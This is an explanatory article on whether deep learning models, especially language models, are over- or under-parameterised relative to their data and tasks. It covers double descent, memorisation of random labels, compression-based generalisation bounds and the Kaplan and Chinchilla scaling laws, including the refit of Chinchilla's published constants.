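# Are deep learning models over-parameterised or under-parameterised for their tasks?

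## What is a model's size measured against?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and its size usually means how many it has. Researchers call a network over-parameterised when it has more parameters than it needs, and under-parameterised when it has too few. These terms don't specify what determines the number needed. It could be the training data or the work the network has to do afterwards on new material, so the same network can be too large by one measure and too small by the other. This is much of the reason competent people describe deep learning in opposite terms.

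### Parameters, loss and features

The straight line y = b + wx is about the smallest useful model, with two parameters, b and w. Training means choosing them so that the line passes as close as possible to some known points. The loss measures how far off the line is, for instance as the average squared gap between the line and the points. A large network is trained the same way but has more parameters. An algorithm starts from random values and repeatedly nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. Training error is the error on the examples the algorithm learned from, and test error is the error on examples that the researchers held back. The chapter *Machine Learning Basics* in *Deep Learning*, the textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, distinguishes machine learning from plain optimisation by its need for a low test error as well as a low training error.

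Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a plain-English guide for the US Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which might become "un", "believe" and "able". During training the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that did. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of one bit, and a token given 1 in 1,024 has a loss of ten. (With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.) The smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 124 million parameters and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026). Giving every token in that vocabulary the same probability would produce a loss of about 15.6 bits per token,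 and training reduces it from there. The loss can't reach zero on new text, because writers have choices. After "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, and no model of any size can predict with certainty which one will follow.

A network is made of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes another. Current language models are mostly transformers, in which one list of numbers, the residual stream, passes from layer to layer, and each layer reads from it and adds to it. Some of these layers are feed-forward layers (also called MLP layers), which the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* teaching page describes as two matrices of parameters with one simple function between them. The units in the middle are called neurons. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations.

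A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the activations, so it can be spread over many neurons instead of having its own.

### Four comparisons under one name

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, report that over-parameterisation has no generally accepted formal definition, and they list three common definitions, all of which concern the training data. At least four different comparisons are in use when storage and the task are included.

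The easiest way to measure a model's size is to compare its number of parameters with its number of training examples. *When Bigger is Worse* (2026), a guide to choosing image-recognition models when data is scarce, defines an "overparameterization ratio" as parameters divided by training examples, and its models range from about 300 to about 80,000. The ratio is easy to compute but harder to interpret, because neither a parameter nor a training example is a stable unit.

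A model's parameter count can be a poor guide to the range of functions it can compute. A network that multiplies its input by one 100-by-100 matrix has 10,000 parameters. A network that multiplies by two such matrices in a row has 20,000, but it can compute only the same functions, because the product of the two matrices is another 100-by-100 matrix. Gastpar and colleagues make this point against the raw count. A model with few parameters can also be very flexible. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) cites the family of curves sin(αx), which has one parameter, α, and an infinite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points, suitably placed, that a family of classifiers can sort into two classes in every possible way. If the curve oscillates fast enough, it can match any labelling of any number of suitably placed points.

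The number of training examples is no better as a measure. *Over-parameterization* (2022) objects that redundant samples inflate the count without helping a model generalise. For language models, whose training data is usually counted in tokens, papers disagree on whether there are more parameters or tokens. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) assumes that parameters vastly exceed training tokens, but in the survey of 257 models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026), the typical model has far more training tokens than parameters.

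Other researchers measure a model's size against what it needs to fit its data exactly. *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) calls fitting data exactly, including the noise, "interpolation", and treats over-parameterisation as what makes interpolation possible and leaves room to choose among the fits. When parameters outnumber data points, infinitely many parameter settings generally reproduce the data (*Neural Network Approximation*, 2020). For a language model, an exact fit would mean predicting every token of the training text with near-certainty, which is close to memorising it.

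Authors differ on how demanding this test should be. *Offline Contextual Bandits with Overparameterized Models* (2020) calls a family of models over-parameterised if one of its members fits the training data as well as any model could. One of the definitions that Gastpar and colleagues list is much stricter, and requires the system to be able to fit any labels on many more inputs than the training set contains. *Over-parameterization* shows a problem with the looser definition, which would count even a straight line that happens to separate two clusters of points as over-parameterised. It seems better to require both an exact fit and many different parameter settings that achieve it. "Over-parameterised relative to the data" has that meaning from here on.

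*A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021), an overview of the theory, adds the condition that the trained model must actually fit its training data exactly, as well as being able to. A penalty on large parameters can prevent this. The smallest size at which a model fits the data exactly is the interpolation threshold, where test error peaks in double descent.

A third way to measure a model's size is to compare the number of bits it can store with the number of bits in its data. GPT-2's 124 million parameters, at 32 bits each, take up roughly 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. This is an upper limit, since a trained network may use far less of each parameter to hold information about its data. The data should be measured after the best possible compression, because a file that repeats one sentence a million times is long but contains very little information. People often call the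 amount a model can store its "capacity", but the term is ambiguous without a unit. Shi and colleagues distinguish seven quantities that go by that name in research on features alone.

The last comparison is between the model and the task, regardless of the training set. A model is under-parameterised relative to its task if, even with unlimited data and the best possible setting of its parameters, its loss on new material would stay above the lowest loss that any model could reach. This is the hardest of the four comparisons to measure, because nobody observes either the best setting or the lowest possible loss. A high test loss doesn't establish that a model is under-parameterised, since too little data or a poor training run could produce a similar result. *Machine Learning Basics* makes a related distinction between the functions a family of models contains and the smaller set that an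 imperfect training algorithm can find.

### A polynomial with ten coefficients

Polynomials make the difference visible, because here one can work out both the best fit and what the task needs. *Machine Learning Basics* uses a degree-9 polynomial:

y = b + w₁x + w₂x² + … + w₉x⁹

A polynomial of degree nine in x has ten coefficients, which are its parameters. The data are either 5 or 1,000 points, all at different values of x, that lie exactly on either a straight line or a polynomial curve of degree 30. The task is to predict the height of that line or curve at new values of x.

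Fitting a degree-9 polynomial to five points from the line leaves ten unknowns and only five conditions. If a polynomial passes through the points, at x₁ to x₅, we can add any nonzero constant multiple of (x − x₁)(x − x₂)(x − x₃)(x − x₄)(x − x₅) to it. This product is zero at all five points, so the fit stays exact while the curve changes everywhere else. There are therefore infinitely many exact fits, including the line, but training may not find the line. In the textbook's illustration, the data come from a quadratic, and the degree-9 fit goes through every training point but has a deep valley between two of them that the true curve lacks.

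A thousand points on the line remove that freedom. Two different polynomials of degree 9 or less can agree at no more than nine points, so the line is the only one that passes through all thousand, and the eight higher coefficients must be zero.

If the five points come from the degree-30 curve, the degree-9 model can still fit them with zero training error in infinitely many ways, but none of these fits is the right curve. The difference between a degree-30 polynomial and a degree-9 one has degree 30, so it is zero in at most 30 places, and the model's prediction is wrong everywhere else. The model has twice as many parameters as data points, but 21 fewer than the 31 it would need to represent the source curve.

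With a thousand points from the same curve, the polynomial has too few coefficients to bring even the training error to zero, because it can pass through at most 30 of the points.

| Training data | Settings that fit every point | Relative to the data | Relative to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points, straight line | infinitely many | over-parameterised | large enough |
| 1,000 points, straight line | one | not over-parameterised | large enough |
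| 5 points, degree-30 curve | infinitely many | over-parameterised | under-parameterised |
| 1,000 points, degree-30 curve | none | not over-parameterised | under-parameterised |

Going from 5 data points to 1,000 changes whether the model is over- or under-parameterised relative to the data, but not relative to the task. Using the same number of points from a different source changes the answer only for the task.

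The rival definitions give different answers for a degree-9 polynomial fitted to the thousand points from a line. By the count, it is nowhere near over-parameterised, because it has ten parameters and a thousand examples. Under the loose version of exact fit, it is over-parameterised, because a perfect fit exists. *Over-parameterization* proposes that a model is over-parameterised if it could lose some of its parameters and still bring the training loss close to zero. The polynomial meets this definition too, since it could lose eight. A little noise in the data would reverse the last two answers, because no degree-9 polynomial passes through a thousand scattered points.

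We can also compare storage, ignoring rounding and taking the x values as known. At 32 bits each, the model's ten coefficients hold 320 bits. Listing the heights of a thousand points takes 32,000 bits, but if the points lie on a line, two coefficients, or 64 bits, describe them all. Describing the degree-30 curve takes 31 coefficients, or 992 bits, which is more than the model can hold.

Models can be under-parameterised to different extents, although the term suggests a yes-or-no property. For example, a polynomial of degree 9 or less has at most ten coefficients, too few to match either x³⁰ or the Chebyshev polynomial of degree 30 exactly. Between −1 and 1, x³⁰ is nearly flat except near the ends, where it rises steeply. A well-chosen ten-coefficient polynomial stays within 0.1 of it throughout, so the missing coefficients hardly matter. The Chebyshev polynomial swings between −1 and 1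 thirty times over the same interval, and the ten-coefficient approximation with the smallest maximum error is a flat line at zero.

### Which comparison people have in mind

Theorists of interpolation such as Belkin call a model over-parameterised when it has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. People who argue that today's language models are not over-parameterised usually point out instead that developers train them on many more tokens than the models have parameters.

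Interpretability researchers, who study what networks represent internally, tend to measure a model's size against its task. Trenton Bricken, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken* (March 2024) that models are "dramatically underparameterized, given the complexity of the task". Patel's response illustrates the confusion over the term. He first thought Bricken was calling the models over-parameterised, and asked whether that was the regime in which generalisation happens. Bricken replied that he meant the opposite, and that people in deep learning don't typically talk this way. A year later, in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, he went further and told Patel that work on superposition shows models are "always under-parametrized".

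In the experiments behind that view, a model's size could be measured only against its task. Anthropic's *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023) explains that the company's earlier study of superposition, in which small networks represent more features than they have neurons, covered only "the infinite-data, underfitting regime". With infinite data, there is no finite training set to memorise or fit exactly.

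The argument from token counts and Bricken's claim both imply that language models are not over-parameterised, but neither supports the other. A ten-coefficient polynomial fitted to a thousand points from a straight line has a hundred points for each coefficient, but it still has five times as many coefficients as the line requires.

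## Why were neural networks called over-parameterised?

The term "over-parameterised" comes mostly from the image classifiers of the 2010s. Many of these networks had dozens of parameters for every training image, and training could reduce their error on those images to zero. They also did well on new images, although classical statistics predicted that such models would do badly, and theorists spent years trying to explain why.

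### Bias and variance

The prediction rests on a standard way of splitting up test error. Imagine drawing many training sets from the same source and training a fresh copy of a model on each. For any new input, the copies' predictions scatter around an average. Bias is the distance from that average to the correct value, and variance measures how widely the predictions scatter. For squared error,

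expected test error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is the part that nobody could predict from the input. A straight line fitted to points from a curve has a high bias, because no line follows a curve, and a low variance, because moving a few points barely tilts it. A degree-9 polynomial fitted to ten noisy points has the opposite problem. It passes through all ten, so every measurement error bends it, and another ten points would give a very different curve.

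According to the bias-variance trade-off, adding parameters lowers a model's bias and raises its variance, so test error first falls and then rises in a U shape. A model that can fit anything should therefore have high variance and a high test error. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) cites a textbook's warning that a model with zero training error will typically generalise poorly. Under a related rule, a model should have no more parameters than there are data points. *Deep Learning Over-Parameterization* (Baldi, 2024) traces that rule to the least-squares regression of the late 1700s, and mentions published advice that deep learning needs 10 or even 50 training examples per parameter.

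### Networks that memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the conflict hard to ignore with an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, or 24 to 35 per training image. They trained each network on the true labels, then replaced every label with a random one and trained it again with the same settings.

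| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

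Random labels have no connection with the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising them, and its accuracy on new images stays at 10%, the same as random guessing. The networks did memorise them, and training took only a small constant factor longer than on the true labels. The networks could even fit the labels when Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise. These networks were therefore over-parameterised relative to the data in a strong sense, since they could fit both the true labels and arbitrary ones.

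Regularisation helped the networks generalise when the labels were true, but it couldn't be the main reason they did. The term covers any technique that discourages complicated solutions. Weight decay, for example, penalises large parameters, and random cropping trains the network on shifted versions of each picture. The accuracies in the table come from training with both switched off. Switching both on raised the Inception network's accuracy by about three percentage points, to 89.05%. Regularisation mattered more on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, where switching off all the regularisers cut the test accuracy of a larger Inception network from 77.84% to 59.80%. But 59.80% is still far above the 0.1% expected from blind guessing, even though the unregularised network could also memorise 95.20% of a set of random labels.

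The experiment also undermined theories that bound the gap between training and test error by measuring how flexible a whole class of models is. They measure flexibility by VC dimension or by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the class can fit random labels. These networks fit random labels almost perfectly, so the resulting bounds are too loose to rule out any test error. In a 2021 republication, *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang and colleagues turned this into a test for any proposed explanation. A measure that takes the same value on true and random labels can't explain generalisation, because the same network generalises when trained on true labels and fails completely when trained on random ones.

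### Double descent, worked out for linear regression

Belkin and colleagues proposed that the U-shaped curve was only the first part of a longer curve, which they called double descent. As a model grows, its test error falls, rises to a peak at the interpolation threshold, and then falls again. The same pattern occurs in linear regression, where we can calculate it.

Suppose a model's prediction is b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ, with p parameters and n training examples. If X is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs and y is the list of answers, an exact fit requires Xb = y, which is n equations in p unknowns. When p is smaller than n, there is generally no exact fit, and least squares gives b = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. When p is larger than n, there are infinitely many exact fits, and the training procedure determines which one we get.

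Gradient descent, the usual procedure, changes b at each step by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If it starts from b = 0, it must end at a weighted sum of them too, so b = Xᵀa for some list a of n numbers. Putting this into Xb = y gives XXᵀa = y, and therefore

b = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

Any other exact fit is b + v, for some nonzero v with Xv = 0. Since b·v = a·(Xv) = 0, b and v are perpendicular, and by Pythagoras ‖b + v‖² = ‖b‖² + ‖v‖². So gradient descent ends at the exact fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared coefficients, even though the loss has no term that penalises large ones.

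For the error, suppose that the inputs are independent standard normal variables and that the correct answer is β·x plus noise of variance σ². Write r² for ‖β‖², the strength of the signal. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, show that as n and p grow with a fixed ratio γ = p/n, the excess error (the squared error beyond the unavoidable noise) approaches

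σ² γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1

r² (1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived exact formulas for finite n and p when the inputs are normal. If the model includes every variable that matters, the average excess error is

σ² p/(n − p − 1) for p ≤ n − 2

r² (1 − n/p) + σ² n/(p − n − 1) for p ≥ n + 2

and it is infinite in between. Below the threshold, the whole error is variance. Above it, there is also a bias. The training inputs span only n of the p possible directions, and the smallest-norm fit is zero in all the others, so it captures on average a fraction n/p of the squared length of β and misses the rest.

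With 100 examples and both the signal and the noise equal to 1, the exact formulas give these values:

| Parameters | Bias term | Variance term | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0 | 1.02 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 0.09 | 11.1 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 1.0 |

(The large-n formulas of Hastie and colleagues give 9 and 10.1 at 90 and 110 parameters, and nearly the same values as the exact ones at 50 and 1,000.)

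The peak comes from the noise. With almost as many parameters as examples, some combination of the inputs hardly varies in the training data, and the model needs enormous coefficients along it to reproduce the noise in the answers. Those coefficients ruin its predictions on new inputs. With 1,000 parameters, the model still reproduces all the noise, but it can do so with small adjustments to many coefficients, whose effects mostly cancel out on a new input.

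A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of r², which is 1 here, so going from 110 parameters to the 1,000 in the last row only brings the error back to that of ignoring the data. Hastie and colleagues show that, in this setting, a model past the threshold never beats predicting zero unless the signal is stronger than the noise. The second descent removes the damage that noise does near the threshold, but the large model can be the best one only if its extra parameters also add something useful.

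Belkin, Hsu and Xu give an example where having more parameters than training examples reduces error. The value to be predicted depends on 100 variables, the noise variance is 1/25 of the signal variance, and there are 40 training examples. If the model receives a random selection of the variables, its average squared error, including the noise, is 1.04 with no variables, higher with any number from 1 to 40, and about 0.67 with all 100. But if someone knows in advance which variables matter most and adds those first, the best model uses at most 40. So having more parameters than data is most useful when nobody can tell beforehand which of many weak predictors to use. Image recognition from raw pixels is a similar problem.

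### Double descent in neural networks

Belkin and colleagues found the same curve in models that people used in practice. They trained a two-layer network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, leaving its first layer at random values, so that training amounted to linear regression on random features. Test error peaked at 10,000 features, where the model was no better than chance. With more features, the error fell below the lowest that any smaller model had reached. They also trained an ordinary two-layer network on 4,000 digits, and there the threshold was about 40,000 parameters, or ten per image, because the network outputs ten numbers for each image, one for each possible digit. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees and aren't neural networks, also showed double descent.

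The following year, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, extended this to larger image classifiers and to transformers that translated between languages. They also replaced the parameter count with a measure that includes the training procedure. The effective model complexity of a procedure is the largest number of examples on which it reaches roughly zero training error:

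EMC = max { n : average training error on n examples ≤ ε }

They set ε to 0.1. They hypothesised that when the EMC is well below or well above the number of training examples, any change that raises the EMC lowers the test error, and that when the two are about equal, such a change may lower or raise the test error. They had no precise definition of "well below" or "well above", which makes the hypothesis hard to refute, but the hypothesis still led to predictions that can't be made from the parameter count alone.

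Longer training lets a network fit more examples, which raises the EMC, so a single large network can cross the threshold during training. Nakkiran and colleagues found cases in which test error fell, rose and fell again as training went on.

More data can also make a model worse, because it moves the threshold. Some of their translation models had a higher test loss after training on 18,000 examples than on 4,000. The formulas for linear regression give the same result, which is the subject of Nakkiran's *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019). With 110 parameters and unit signal and noise, the excess error rises from about 1.4 with 50 examples to about 11 with 100, because the extra examples take the model from well past the threshold to right beside it.

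Wrong labels made these effects much stronger, and Nakkiran and colleagues often deliberately mislabelled 10 to 20% of the training images. With correct labels, their standard image network showed only a plateau at the threshold on CIFAR-10, but it showed a peak on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, even without added errors. Most of the effects also disappeared when they stopped training at the best moment. The peak appeared mostly when a model had just enough capacity to fit imperfect data and was trained until it did.

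### Why training finds a solution that generalises

A network past its threshold can fit the training data exactly in many ways, and some of these fits perform terribly on new data. For instance, a network trained on correct labels for the training images and wrong labels for the test images would fit the training set perfectly but misclassify the test images. Researchers call it implicit regularisation when the training process favours some solutions over others without any added penalty. The smallest-norm result for gradient descent is the standard example.

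Belkin and colleagues argued that functions with small norms are smooth, and that larger models can represent smoother functions. They fitted ten data points exactly, first with 40 random features and then with 4,000. The norm of the coefficients, rescaled for the number of features, fell from about 695 to 159, and the fitted curve looked smoother.

Norms can't be the whole explanation, though. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits exactly with a smallest-norm linear method and got a test error of only 1.2%. Better image preparation halved that error, but the norm rose from about 220 to 390. Roi Livni of Tel Aviv University told Communications of the ACM that attempts to find a general bias towards smooth solutions in neural networks had failed, and that one might not exist.

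There is also evidence that the choice of algorithm matters less than people assumed. Standard training is stochastic, meaning each step uses a small random batch of examples, and many researchers credited this randomness with steering networks towards good solutions. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) cites two results against that view. Large networks did nearly as well when every step used all the data, and networks also generalised competitively when their parameters were picked at random until a setting fit the training data. If random picking works, most of the settings that fit the training data must also generalise well.

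One reason could be that the good solutions are flat, meaning that many of their parameters can change a little without raising the loss. Such solutions occupy more volume, so a random search or a training run is more likely to land on one. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, measured this with the effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the data pins down:

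N = Σ λᵢ/(λᵢ + α)

Here λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in direction i and α is a chosen constant. A sharply curved direction adds about 1 to the total, and a flat one adds almost nothing. Among models with training loss near zero, effective dimensionality kept falling as the models grew, and lower values went with lower test error. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024), using a different measure on CIFAR-10, also found that past the threshold, networks with more parameters effectively used fewer of them on new images.

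### Wilson's case that nothing here is peculiar to neural networks

In 2025, Wilson argued that the puzzle was a misunderstanding, because fitting noise without harm, double descent and success with surplus parameters all occur in much simpler models, and decades-old theory explains them. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) and Wilson both trace double descent back to work from 1989.

Wilson's central idea is the soft inductive bias, which allows every function but penalises complicated ones. The traditional way to prevent overfitting is to forbid complicated functions, for example by allowing only low-degree polynomials. Wilson instead fitted a degree-15 polynomial with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with its power of x, so the fit uses high powers only where they are needed to match the data. Across three problems and a range of data sizes, it did at least as well as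 both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial. A degree-150 version could fit pure noise perfectly and still gave sensible curves on structured data, the same behaviour that surprised Zhang and colleagues in neural networks. Wilson also repeated their experiment with partly wrong labels using a Gaussian process, a classical method that can correspond to a model with infinitely many parameters, and got the same pattern.

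The theory behind this is a bound that depends on which solution training finds, and ignores how many others the model could have represented. Before seeing the data, give every possible trained model h a weight P(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

If shorter descriptions get more weight, a model that compresses to C bits has ln(1/P(h)) of roughly C ln 2. The bound therefore depends on the size of the trained network after compression. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, a network that fits the images perfectly and compresses to 10,000 bits has a test error of at most about 26%, whether it has a thousand parameters or a billion. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain about 166,000 bits, since each label carries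 3.3 bits. The bound then exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing, as it should, so this approach passes the test that Zhang and colleagues set. It can also give useful guarantees. Wilson cites a 2022 result that guarantees an error below 16.6% on CIFAR-10 for a network with millions of parameters.

Wilson's explanation seems to resolve the original paradox. Extra parameters do no harm if training ends at a simple solution, and the number of parameters is a poor guide to how simple that solution is. The explanation is less complete for neural networks. Wilson built the preference for simplicity into the polynomial by hand, whereas in a network it comes from the architecture and the training, and it appears to be stronger in larger networks. Flat solutions help explain this, because parameters that tolerate small changes need fewer digits and so compress well. But Wilson still calls it an open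 question why larger models have a stronger preference, and grants that networks differ from other models in other ways, above all in learning their own features from the data.

### How many examples can a network really fit?

Much of this debate assumed that a network can fit about as many examples as it has parameters. Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues tested this assumption in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* (2024). They trained a network on a small sample and, if it reached 100% training accuracy, retrained it from scratch on a larger sample, until it failed. After a failure, they tried three more random starts. They also confirmed that training had settled at a minimum of the loss, so that they wouldn't mistake an unfinished run for a network that had reached its capacity. To have enough data, they generated 20 million synthetic images in ten classes.

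With random labels, the networks fitted far fewer images than they had parameters, although the number grew in proportion to the parameter count. With true labels, convolutional networks, which detect the same local patterns everywhere in an image, fitted more images than they had parameters, while plain fully connected networks fitted fewer. The convolutional networks may have learned rules that covered many images, much as two coefficients can fit a thousand points on a line. Networks with a larger advantage on true labels over random ones also had a smaller gap between training and test performance, with a correlation of −0.93 for convolutional networks.

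Networks also fit more correctly labelled images when trained with a stochastic optimiser than when trained on all the data at once, even though stochastic training is supposed to limit memorisation. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues also raised capacity by training in a smaller random subspace of the parameters, and they concluded that standard networks are often "parameter-wasteful".

This is consistent with the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, whose networks had at least 24 parameters per image and did memorise the random labels. But it means that one parameter per example is not a real boundary. A network with twice as many parameters as examples could fail to fit random labels, and one with half as many could fit all the examples if their labels are easy to learn.

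Even at the time, it was doubtful whether networks trained on ImageNet were over-parameterised. Belkin and colleagues estimated that fitting its roughly one million images and one thousand classes exactly might take a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had. They suggested that the classical U-shaped curve described those networks better. Yet Zhang and colleagues trained an Inception network with far fewer parameters that memorised 95% of random ImageNet labels. The billion-parameter estimate assumes that the network must match a thousand output numbers for every image, but classifying an image correctly only requires the output for the right class to be the largest. Whether the network counts as over-parameterised relative to its data therefore depends on whether fitting means matching every output or only classifying the images correctly.

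### What changed after 2024

Research on double descent continues. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies it in models that generate images, and *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) approaches it through data compression. But it has lost standing as a guide to practice. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) class it as an edge case, interesting for testing theories but of little direct concern to builders of large models. They point out that it generally doesn't appear when researchers measure how language models or image transformers improve with size, and suggest that ordinary regularisation, including early stopping, may explain its absence.

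A second possible reason is that those models never come near the threshold. Wilson remarks in passing that large language models are often not over-parameterised.

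## Do today's language models have more parameters than data?

Almost none of today's language models have more parameters than training tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter. Meta trained Llama-3-8B (2024), which has 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 1,875 per parameter, roughly 1,100 times the ratio for GPT-3.

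People who argue from these ratios say over-parameterisation peaked between 2020 and 2022, when developers trained very large models on comparatively little text. They argue that data has since grown so much faster than models that the classical account of bias, variance and overfitting applies again.

The number of tokens per parameter doesn't by itself determine whether a model can fit its training data exactly, because a network can fit many more examples when they follow rules it can learn. But Llama-3-8B is far too small to fit its data exactly. It would have to reproduce 1,875 tokens for each parameter, and a 32-bit number can't hold the unpredictable part of that much text. It is less clear whether GPT-3 could fit its own training data exactly.

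### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The ratio of parameters to data depends mostly on how developers choose to allocate computation. A transformer with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to process a token, and about 4N more to calculate how to adjust its parameters. Training on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation must halve the number of training tokens to double the number of parameters.

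Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, recommended using most of any increase in training computation to make the model larger. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and fitted formulas, called scaling laws, to the losses. By their estimate, the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the best number of tokens to C^0.27, where C is the training computation. With ten times the computation, the best model would be 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much text. Large models learned more from each token, so the way to reach a given loss with the least computation was to train a very large model and stop well before its loss levelled off.

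Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times as large needs only about five times as much data to avoid a penalty from overfitting. At their standard settings, they trained on their collection of 23 billion tokens of text nearly six times over. They still saw no overfitting, except possibly in the very largest models.

By early 2022, the leading language models had very few training tokens per parameter. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) lists five of them, all with fewer than two. One, Megatron-Turing NLG, had more parameters (530 billion) than training tokens (270 billion).

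Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind concluded that these models were much too large for their compute budgets. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments, they fixed the amount of computation, C, trained models of many sizes on as many tokens as that allowed, and compared the final losses. For each value of C, the loss was lowest at an intermediate size. As C grew, the best model size and amount of data grew at almost the same rate, as C^0.49 and C^0.51 respectively.

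To test this result, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. The training used about as much computation as that of DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

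Part of the disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues came from the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually, and the loss reaches its best value only once the rate is low. Kaplan and colleagues used a schedule of the same length for every run. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that the loss partway through a long schedule is worse than it would have been if the schedule had ended there, so training on less data looked less effective than it was.

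Another explanation is that Kaplan and colleagues used mostly small models and didn't count the embeddings, the parameters that convert tokens into lists of numbers and back. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) applies both choices to the Chinchilla formula and gets growth rates close to Kaplan's. The embeddings matter most in small models. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, they account for a quarter of the parameters in the model called 3.7B and under 1% of those in the largest.

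### How much of the loss comes from size, and how much from data?

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to the loss of all their models:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The constant E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because a writer's next word is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss that a transformer with N parameters would have even after perfect training, so it measures how under-parameterised the model is for its task. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens. It doesn't measure memorisation, because these models were trained on almost every token only once, so their training loss is also an estimate of their test loss.

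The published values, for a loss in nats, are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For GPT-3 they give

size term: 406.4/(1.75 × 10¹¹)^0.34 ≈ 0.06

data term: 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 ≈ 0.25

and for Llama-3-8B

size term: 406.4/(8 × 10⁹)^0.34 ≈ 0.17

data term: 410.7/(1.5 × 10¹³)^0.28 ≈ 0.08

So GPT-3 was short of data, and Llama-3-8B is short of parameters.

The published values were wrong, however. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research institute Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original data points from the position and colour of the dots in a chart, then fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366, which matched the recovered data much better. Hoffmann's team confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early. The team had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data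 term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Size term, published | Data term, published | Size term, refit | Data term, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,875 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.03 |

The conclusion about both models still holds, although GPT-3's shortage of data looks smaller and Llama-3-8B's shortage of parameters looks more one-sided. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a separate fit, based on a public collection of web text, that gives the same values as the refit for both models to two decimal places.

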